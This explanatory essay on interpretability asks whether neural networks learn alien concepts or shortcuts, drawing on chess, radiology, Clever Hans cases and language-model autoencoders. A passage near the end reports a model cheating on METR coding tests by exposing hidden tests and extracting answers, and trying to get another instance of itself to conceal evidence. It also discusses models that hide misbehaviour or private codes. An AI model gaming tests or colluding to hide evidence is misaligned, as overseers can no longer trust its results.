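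One of Boge's examples is a network that generates pictures. Researchers found units that were active where the picture showed trees, and as they set more of these units to zero, fewer trees appeared. Within that task, the units worked like a concept of trees. But other units in such networks produced greyish-violet smudges, which could turn up in a picture of a bedroom. Boge thinks nobody with a concept of beds would connect beds with smudges, and he concludes that the network had learned correlations between sets of pixels.

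Proxies can still track important quantities. In a study that Boge describes, physicists trained a network to pick out simulated particle collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the collisions to remove information about the particle's mass. In one version of the simulation, the network's performance fell to chance. In another, it fell to chance only when they also removed information about the angles at which the decay products flew off. The network evidently relied on both quantities, although nobody had taught it any physics.

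Physicists often calculate complex quantities, such as the mass of a decayed particle, from simpler measurements. In another study, a deep network that searched for a simulated heavy particle did better with the simpler measurements alone than with the calculated quantities alone. It may have found something in the measurements that the calculated quantities left out. The evidence isn't strong, since the network's advantage over other classifiers was much smaller in a second simulation.

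Recognising what a network has found is easiest when somebody already knows the answer. SciNet, a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum, compresses its data into a layer of three units. After training, one unit tracked the damping constant, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could see this because they knew to plot the units against those two constants. If the pendulum had followed an undiscovered law, they would not have known what to compare the units with.

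Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. A network with a Clever Hans problem relies on subtle shortcuts, whereas an "actually smart" network relies on features that are just as hard for people to see but that occur throughout the data and are useful for prediction and discovery. Scientists then have a successful network but lack the concepts to understand why it succeeds or to build their own theories from it. Boge claims that this could easily happen, not that it must, and that interpretability methods will help less the more new concepts a subject requires.

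Boge also explains why he doesn't simply say that networks have alien concepts. Changes that people hardly notice can make a network misclassify a picture completely. If a wanted man got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, nobody would say that the officer had an alien concept of the man; we would wonder what was wrong with the officer. This comparison is a reason not to ascribe rich concepts to the image classifiers Boge discusses, but it matters less to the radiologist. If her model relies on a proxy for something no human has a concept of, her tool returns nothing readable, whether or not the proxy is a full concept.

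The distinction affects what she could do next, because a machine with real concepts might teach them to her, whereas Boge expects a machine with mere proxies to give reasons that sound like nonsense. He based that on language models from 2022. Later models explain themselves much more fluently, so the danger now is that they confabulate plausible reasons.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that definition, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody understands now. People may therefore be able to learn a model's concept even if it is non-human in this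 sense.

### Predictive features that may be artefacts

Boge's contrast leaves out features that predict well across the available data but aren't about what people want to study. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls these artefacts. He starts with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a famous case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

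Most researchers assumed that networks made such mistakes because they had fitted random noise in their training data. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering pictures of one kind of object, such as dogs, until a network classified them as cats, and then labelling them as cats. They trained a new network only on pictures relabelled in this way, and it did well on ordinary photographs. The labels looked wrong to people, so the new network must have learned a pattern that people miss and that real cats also have. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training data, the resulting networks made fewer mistakes on altered pictures but were less accurate on ordinary ones.

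Buckner connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald so far has also been grue, yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. W. V. Quine suggested that people generalise with "green" because evolution fitted them to notice properties that helped their ancestors. That gives some reason to trust human concepts in everyday matters, but little reason to trust them in protein folding, where noticing the right properties didn't help anyone's ancestors. So the fact that a feature seems unnatural to people is weak evidence against using it.

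Predictive success is weak evidence in its favour, though, because artefacts can also predict well. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, but the lens produced the flare. When Buckner cycled a route through a German forest, sunlight flickering between the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. That year, the aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it wasn't a property of the forest.

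Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up simple waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at $x = 0$, the sum of the first $N$ waves is

$$S_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

Just after the jump, at $x = \pi/2N$, the sum peaks at about 1.18, although the true signal is 1. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but hardly lowers it. An engineer can therefore use the peak to locate the jump, but will be wrong by about 18 per cent if they use it to measure the signal's strength.

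Dismissing every inscrutable feature as an artefact would also be a mistake. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may look striking to another bird. The colours help explain how the birds choose mates, whether or not people can see them. Whether something is an artefact depends on what someone wants to know. A lens flare is a defect in a passport photograph, but a director may add one to a film on purpose.

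Buckner proposes several ways to tell whether a feature is an artefact. Researchers can look for its origin in the design of the network. For example, they traced the chequerboard patterns in early computer-generated pictures to a setting called the stride length, and then learned to reduce them. They can also apply very different methods to the same data, because a feature that all the methods find is less likely to come from any one of them. This is weaker evidence when all the methods are neural networks, since they may share the design choice that produces the artefact. Finally, researchers can intervene on the feature in the world. Migraine medicine changes the aura a person sees but not the forest they are looking at. If changing a pattern in a protein altered how the protein folds, as a network's predictions implied, the pattern would be more than an artefact.

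If all the hospitals process their scans the same way, the radiologist can't tell by testing her model at new hospitals whether it uses an unfamiliar lung texture or a trace of the processing. She would have to change the processing or find out what in the lung produces the texture.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give alien concepts a formal definition. Let $C_M$ be the set of concepts that a machine can understand and $C_H$ the set that a human interpreter can understand. The concepts in

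$$C_M \setminus C_H$$

belong only to the machine, but the interpreter may be able to learn some of them with effort and good explanations. The alien concepts $C_A$ are those that remain untranslatable even then.

They argue that interpretability researchers have to bet that few of these concepts matter, a bet they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has explanatory knowledge within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools. Any general-purpose computer can run the programs of any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand one another's explanations.

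Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the principle. They do not define the complexity classes or say what it would mean to understand "most" of a behaviour. As it stands, the principle is nearly impossible to refute by experiment, because anyone who fails to understand a concept may need more time.

Strong optimism, if true, would still change how to interpret a failed translation. If it covers the radiologist's model, she could in principle acquire any concept she needs, so a failure that persisted after years of good teaching would suggest a problem with the model, the tool or the sheer length of the account. If Boge is right, the failure might instead mean that the model has found something real that nobody can yet think about. Strong optimism covers only systems with explanatory knowledge, roughly those that have learned some structure of their task. A specious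 model that relies on thousands of unrelated tricks could therefore be unreadable without counting against the principle.

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Davidson: what nobody can interpret gives no evidence of language | People identify something as language before they can interpret any of it, and a later decipherment proves them right. |
| Cappelen and Dever: the metasemantics of AI is partly alien | The facts that give human words their meaning turn out to settle what a network's states mean as well. |
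| Boge: networks have proxies, not concepts | Part of a network keeps doing a concept's work in tasks far from its training, and forms sensible links to new concepts. |
| Boge: networks may outrun scientists' concepts | Scientists regularly find that successful networks rely on quantities they already know or soon grasp. |
| Buckner: a given predictive feature may be an artefact | Very different methods find the feature, and changing it in the world has the predicted effects. |
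| Ayonrinde and Jaburi: few alien concepts matter | Someone proves that people cannot grasp a concept on which a genuine model depends, or many genuine models stay opaque despite long effort with tools known to work. |

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn concepts that only a machine has learned. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned the game only by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Winning is the intended task, so nobody has to worry that the program is specious. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

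They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations, some much better than others. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along a good continuation ($z^+$) with those along a poorer one that the program had also considered ($z^-$), and looked for a direction $v$ with

$$v \cdot z^{+} > v \cdot z^{-}$$

throughout the pairs, using as few units as possible. A direction like this may represent a plan that the program follows in the better line. Nobody had to name the concept first, whereas a user of TCAV has to bring her own.

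Most candidates of this kind are useless, so the researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed it. They then checked whether this student chose the stronger program's moves in new positions of the same type more often than a student trained on other positions. They counted a concept as novel if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from games between strong human players.

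Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles based on several concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players received no explanation in words. All four solved a larger share of the new puzzles than of the first set, with gains ranging from 6 to 42 percentage points. Each set had about a dozen puzzles per player, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra puzzle.

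The study gives explanatory optimism some support, but it isn't conclusive. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions from AlphaZero, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the program's style or to the puzzles. A player who finds the correct move also may not have acquired AlphaZero's concept, since a different idea can lead to the same move. The players' learning resembles Sankey's example of learning a language without translating it, because they could improve at AlphaZero's kind of chess without being able to state what they had learned.

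The filter further limits the conclusion because it removed any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples, and those are the concepts people are also least likely to understand. The study therefore shows that some machine concepts are learnable, but it doesn't show how many are beyond human understanding.

If a lesson had failed, the reason would have been unclear. The players might have needed more examples, or better instruction than a list of moves. The direction might not have matched anything AlphaZero uses. The idea might have been too complicated to apply during a game, or it might really have been alien.

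If a similar experiment with X-rays succeeded, it would show that people can learn the model's concept, but unlike the chess experiment, it would leave open whether the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose researchers extracted a direction from the radiologist's classifier and trained doctors to recognise it. If the direction stood for a shortcut, such as one hospital's scanner noise, the doctors might learn to see the noise and agree with the classifier more often.

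### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) found that standard neural networks can be trained to predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can't do. It measured the results by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient from a racial group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On X-rays, including ones from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99. They scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

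The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with an AUC of 0.61. No single part of the image accounted for the result. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays. Nobody could say what the signal was, so it became a much-cited candidate for a feature that networks can detect and people can't conceive of.

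Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later found a fairly ordinary explanation for part of the effect. The networks' predictions depended on how hospitals had taken and processed the images, including contrast and field of view, and these settings differed on average between racial groups in the datasets. The settings don't describe the patient's body, so on Buckner's account they are good candidates for artefacts, at least for anyone interested in anatomy. Lotter also used this finding to adjust diagnostic networks, which reduced the gap between groups in how often the networks missed disease. The rest of the effect could come from other such settings or from something in the body.

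This history is a reason not to call a feature alien too soon. Hospitals can share habits of taking X-rays, so passing the test in new hospitals was weaker evidence of something real in the patient than it had seemed. The part that Lotter explained also required no new concept. Radiographers have always known about contrast and field of view, but it was hard to think of looking there.

### New words for what models know

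If a model has useful concepts that people lack, people might give them names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words fit human concepts, and that researchers should coin new ones, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines don't quite share. A good new word would be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative.

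Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers adjust the new word's embedding, using examples of responses that fit the intended meaning, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In their first experiments, one new word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers more varied. These experiments show that the technique works, but length and variety are concepts that people already have words for.

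*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to flattery, wrong answers and more complex concepts, and found that the new words could control them. The models were also asked what the new words meant. One model said the word for wrong answers meant a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers, which is close but leaves out answers that are complete and coherent but wrong.

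The researchers tested such descriptions by intervention. They put each description into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. A description that passes is useful for steering the model, but it may leave out part of what the word does.

Some of the descriptions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but affect the model much as the new word does. One model that had learned a word for very short answers offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for a "lack" answer did make its answers shorter. People could not have guessed that meaning from a dictionary, but once the researchers had tried the word, they could describe its effect in one sentence.

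## What do specious models look like, and what exposed them?

The radiologist's model may also be specious. Researchers have exposed many such models. The first hint sometimes came from a translator, sometimes from new data, and sometimes from someone who didn't believe the score. An older case, the horse Clever Hans, shows how such an investigation can go.

### Clever Hans

In Germany in the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse named Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed to read, add and know the calendar. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing this with numbers on cards. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials. When nobody present could see the card, he was right in 8 per cent of 49 trials. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so the gap couldn't be due to Hans being tired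 or upset. To test addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear without knowing the other's number. Hans got 3 sums out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the questioners knew the answer.

By then Pfungst knew that Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but not what the horse was doing instead. He fitted it with large blinders. Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when it could see the questioner and 6 per cent when it couldn't. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found that he bent forward slightly after asking a question and jerked his head up a little at the correct tap, without knowing that he did either. Pfungst identified these head movements as the cue, not the facial expressions that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in machine learning, describes. Finally, he gave the signals on purpose.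 When he asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

Von Osten's own explanation, that Hans heard the questioner's inner speech, had passed a test. When he blocked the sound, for example with lined ear-muffs, Hans failed in 95 per cent of 20 trials, and when he let the sound through, Hans succeeded in all 28. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers even when he hadn't silently asked the question. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. An intervention can thus seem to confirm a false explanation if the person who carries it out knows what is supposed to happen.

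A flawed test nearly cleared the horse Hans of relying on visual cues, too. Von Osten's first blinders were so small that in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans answered correctly in 72 per cent of those. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that Hans didn't need to see the questioner, and a Berlin newspaper reported something very similar.

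### Tags on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a machine equivalent of Clever Hans. The classifier used Fisher vectors, a technique that deep networks have largely displaced, and the benchmark, PASCAL VOC, dates from 2007. The surface criterion was average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45 per cent for horses and a deep network scored 81.60, so nobody had reason to prefer one to the other.

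In the researchers' heat maps, the pixels' shares $R_p$ add up to the classifier's output $f(x)$:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The largest shares of the deep network's score fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the bottom left corner, which held a copyright tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost ten years. The classifier no longer detected the horse when Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a picture, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car after they pasted the tag onto it.

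A tag on a fifth of the pictures can't account for a score of 80 per cent, so the classifier must have used other cues as well. To find them, the researchers grouped similar heat maps. Some groups centred on the tag, one on hurdles and other features of show jumping, and one on horses with riders. The classifier was therefore recognising horses in some pictures and relying on other cues in the rest, a difference that its average precision didn't show.

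The same sorting revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sound. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was usually plain blue because it continued the sky. Changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed the shortcut. The radiologist could miss one in the same way if she only looked through a few dozen readable heat maps.

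Researchers also started with heat maps when studying unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from data without correct answers attached. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that flag unusual images by comparing their heat maps with annotations of the anomalous pixels. Every model was sometimes right for the wrong reason, each in a different way. Combining several models reduced the problem.

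*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) extends the finding to other unsupervised models. It traces the effect mainly to inductive biases, which are a learning method's tendencies to pick up some patterns rather than others, whatever the data. If that is right, removing the tags from a dataset won't be enough, because the method will tend to pick up some other convenient pattern. Developers build many applications on unsupervised models, and each can inherit the fault.

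### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues describe a model much like the radiologist's invented one. They trained a network to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two places (guessing gives 0.5), but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

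Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2 per cent of the NIH scans, so a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone, because recognising the hospital can't help when all the scans come from one. A model's developers can make that comparison with scans they already have.

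Zech and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on the difference between hospitals by training five of them on sets with the same size and overall pneumonia rate. They varied only how the cases were divided between the two sites.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | at NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
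| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the lowest score on familiar hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. Anyone who chose among the five by held-out score would have picked the worst one for a new hospital. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the gaps in the four unbalanced rows are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them.

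Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital each scan came from, and it was right on more than 99.9 per cent of scans from the two training sites. Heat maps showed that it relied heavily on the metal markers technicians place in the picture to show left and right. Covering the markers wouldn't have removed the cue, because when the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 patches, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. A heat map of such a cue would spread over most of the scan, much like the radiologist's blank result.

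### COVID-19

In 2020, scientists built thousands of systems to detect COVID-19 in medical images. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021), some researchers doubted the results from the start and wondered whether the models were picking up arrows and other irrelevant marks.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way several recent papers had. The positive scans came mostly from figures in scientific publications and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on held-out scans but lost half their predictive performance on scans from Spain. Simpler networks lost as much. The drop persisted when the researchers counted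 a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so a different definition of "positive" didn't explain the drop.

The researchers turned to heat maps only after that. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive scan and a negative one. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative scan and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size hardly ever changed the odds as much.

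Even the half of the performance that survived in Spain came partly from another shortcut. The networks relied on how patients stood in front of the machine, which differed between positive and negative scans in the Spanish data too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease, and that a test at new hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that might work nearly everywhere. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain by the time of the X-ray, so a network could learn to detect the drain and would then miss untreated patients.

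Later work looked for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each test whether one image property, such as sharpness, separates positive scans from negative ones. It found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts based on properties that were not tested.

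The problem has continued since the pandemic. *RoentMod* used an image generator to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays, and several current models then gave other diseases a higher probability too. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since lung diseases often occur together. It is a fault if the hospital wants a list of what is visible in the scan, but less clearly a fault if the hospital wants a guess at everything the patient has.

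### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used knee X-rays from an osteoarthritis study to train models to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, as Healthcare in Europe reports. Success at this task would itself be suspicious. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate. The models relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic, according to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The researchers tried to remove these cues but had little success, because the models learned other hidden patterns.

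Hill told Dartmouth Health that it was "almost like dealing with an alien intelligence." But the cues were probably ordinary. People in different places eat different things, so a network that recognises the clinic can guess a patient's diet better than chance. That statistical connection may well be real, so *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* goes too far in saying that the task should have been impossible for a model with real understanding. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that knees show what people eat. Someone who only wanted to guess the diets of patients at those clinics could still use the model.

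### When the cue is valid

Some image classifiers are harder to judge because their cues look like nonsense but are valid within the dataset. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied networks on popular image benchmarks. It defines overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. The method looks for a sufficient input subset, a small set of pixels that lets the network give the same confident answer without the rest of the image. Such a subset might be scattered pixels along the image's border that include no part of the object.

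In both the training set and the test set, pictures of ships may tend to have one sort of edge and pictures of birds another. Whether a network that uses these edges is specious again depends on how we define the task. If the task is to label pictures from the benchmark's distribution $P$, the network has a low error $R_P$ and does what was asked. If the task is to recognise ships, it covers pictures from other sources, with a distribution $Q$. The error that matters is then $R_Q$, which the benchmark score doesn't measure.

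The pixel subsets are worrying because most people who build on an image benchmark have something like the second task in mind. But nobody wrote $Q$ down, and people will disagree about what belongs in it. They would quickly agree about another example in the paper, a classifier that detects skin cancer from a ruler in the photograph, because a doctor's task plainly includes patients nobody has measured with a ruler. A network trained to play the Atari game Video Pinball is more debatable. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it ignored the flippers and nudged the table so precisely that the ball scored indefinitely. The network beats people at the game as programmed, but the same moves would soon end a game on a real pinball table.

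The pixel subsets are also weaker evidence than the edited horse pictures. They show which pixels are enough for the network's answer when the rest of the picture is missing, but the network may still use the ship when it is there. Removing the tag from a horse picture, by contrast, showed that the classifier had needed the tag. The size of a subset is still useful, because it often indicates whether the network has classified the picture correctly. Combining several trained networks, or hiding random parts of the pictures during training, made the subsets more meaningful to people but didn't eliminate the problem.

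The method's designers chose not to favour pixels that make sense to people, because they wanted a faithful account of what the network used. A translator can therefore work perfectly and still return a scatter of dots. If the radiologist got such a scatter, she would have to decide which patients and scanners her model must handle before she could call the model specious.

### Language models that pass exams

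An exam for people tests a small sample of what they are supposed to know. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked when such a sample is enough, and their answer turns on how people misunderstand things. Let $f^*$ be the correct understanding of a concept and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of ways in which people might understand it, rightly or wrongly. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone set if

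$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

A person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one keystone question wrong. A language model could answer them all correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They asked models to define a concept and then use it, for instance by recognising or producing examples, and measured how often a model that defined the concept correctly failed to use it correctly. They found such failures to be pervasive, though the models they tested are now more than a year old.

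The measure assumes that people who can define a concept well can also use it, which is doubtful because plenty of students can define a sonnet but can't write one. To show that a model's failures are unlike human ones, the researchers need evidence that people who give equally good definitions are much better at using the concepts. Their argument about exams doesn't depend on the size of the effect, though. Spectators who credited Hans with arithmetic made a similar assumption, since a person who taps out the right sum has nearly always worked it out.

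More recent models have been caught passing tests by tampering with them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says these take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or breaks the rules of the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the hidden tests checked. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

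| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR itself considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A run that reads the answer from a hidden file is specious, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may therefore underestimate the model, and counting it as a success may credit the model with a skill it lacks. Discarding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. The figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected and on the wording of the prompts and instructions.

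METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice anything worse. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review changed no conclusions.) If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might worry more, since the model might have learned to hide it. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence. A clean record from the next model could therefore mean either that it misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and the record alone wouldn't be enough to tell which.

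### What came first

| Case | First evidence | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans | Changed conditions: the questioner doesn't know the answer | Blinders, then deliberate head movements |
| Horse photographs | Translator: heat map on the tag | Removing the tag and adding it elsewhere |
| Unsupervised models | Translator: heat maps | For anomaly detectors, a comparison with marked anomalies |
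| Pneumonia | New data: scans from Indiana | Varying the rate of disease at each hospital |
| COVID-19 | Suspicion, then new data | Heat maps, then swapped markers |
| Diet from knees | Suspicion: the task is implausible | A search for cues such as equipment and clinic |
| Overinterpretation | Translator: sufficient pixels | Depends on the intended task |
| Potemkin understanding | New questions: use the concept | Disputable without a human comparison |
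| GPT-5.6 Sol | Suspicion: METR already checked for cheating | Exploits in the model's submissions |

None of these investigations began because a translator returned nothing. Where a translator came first, it worked, and the model was exposed by something a person could see, such as a tag in a corner. Overinterpretation comes closest to the radiologist's case, because the pixels look like nonsense, but even there the method identified which pixels were enough for the model to classify the image. These cases therefore give her little reason to treat a blank result as a sign of a specious model, and better reason to compare her model's score within each hospital with its score across all of them, which needs no translator.

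The record is also biased toward obvious shortcuts, because researchers can only report the ones they have found. A copyright tag is much easier to find than a faint trace left by a scanner that every hospital uses. Specious models that no translator can read and that also pass tests on new data would be missing from the table, however many exist.

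## What does a translator's own score measure?

Some translators come with a score for translation quality. If the radiologist saw such a score next to her blank result, she might take a low one as a sign of an alien concept and a high one as a sign that her model is sound. Whether she would be right depends on how the score is calculated. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's activations in English, are a good example because they are trained to optimize a single score.

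An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a short English text as the code. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude language models, and its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains why they rebuild the activation. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly, but they can measure how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. They therefore use this criterion: "We consider an explanation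 to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction."

### The round trip

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the language model under study, which itself stays unchanged. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into an embedding. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation $h$ in the place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the description $z$, and a final linear step turns its own activation into an estimate of $h$. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

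$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\big],$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 per cent of the error from guessing the average. All the vectors are scaled to length 1, so the score depends only on their directions.

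Plain copies of the model did not train well, because the verbalizer had never been trained on activations in place of embeddings and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore cut off pieces of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

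The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces different outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the autoencoders the researchers evaluated.

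### Why the text is in English at all

The loss compares two vectors and has no term for whether a person can read the description or whether it is true. A verbalizer and reconstructor could score very well with a private code in which "teapot" stood for French legal prose. In some early runs without the warm start, the text did turn into gibberish while FVE went up.

The text stays readable because the warm start teaches the verbalizer to write in ordinary sentences, and reinforcement learning penalizes word choices that drift far from that starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. FVE dropped only a little each time, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. They expect that enough further training would produce a code. They haven't seen this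 happen, although writing quality did decline steadily.

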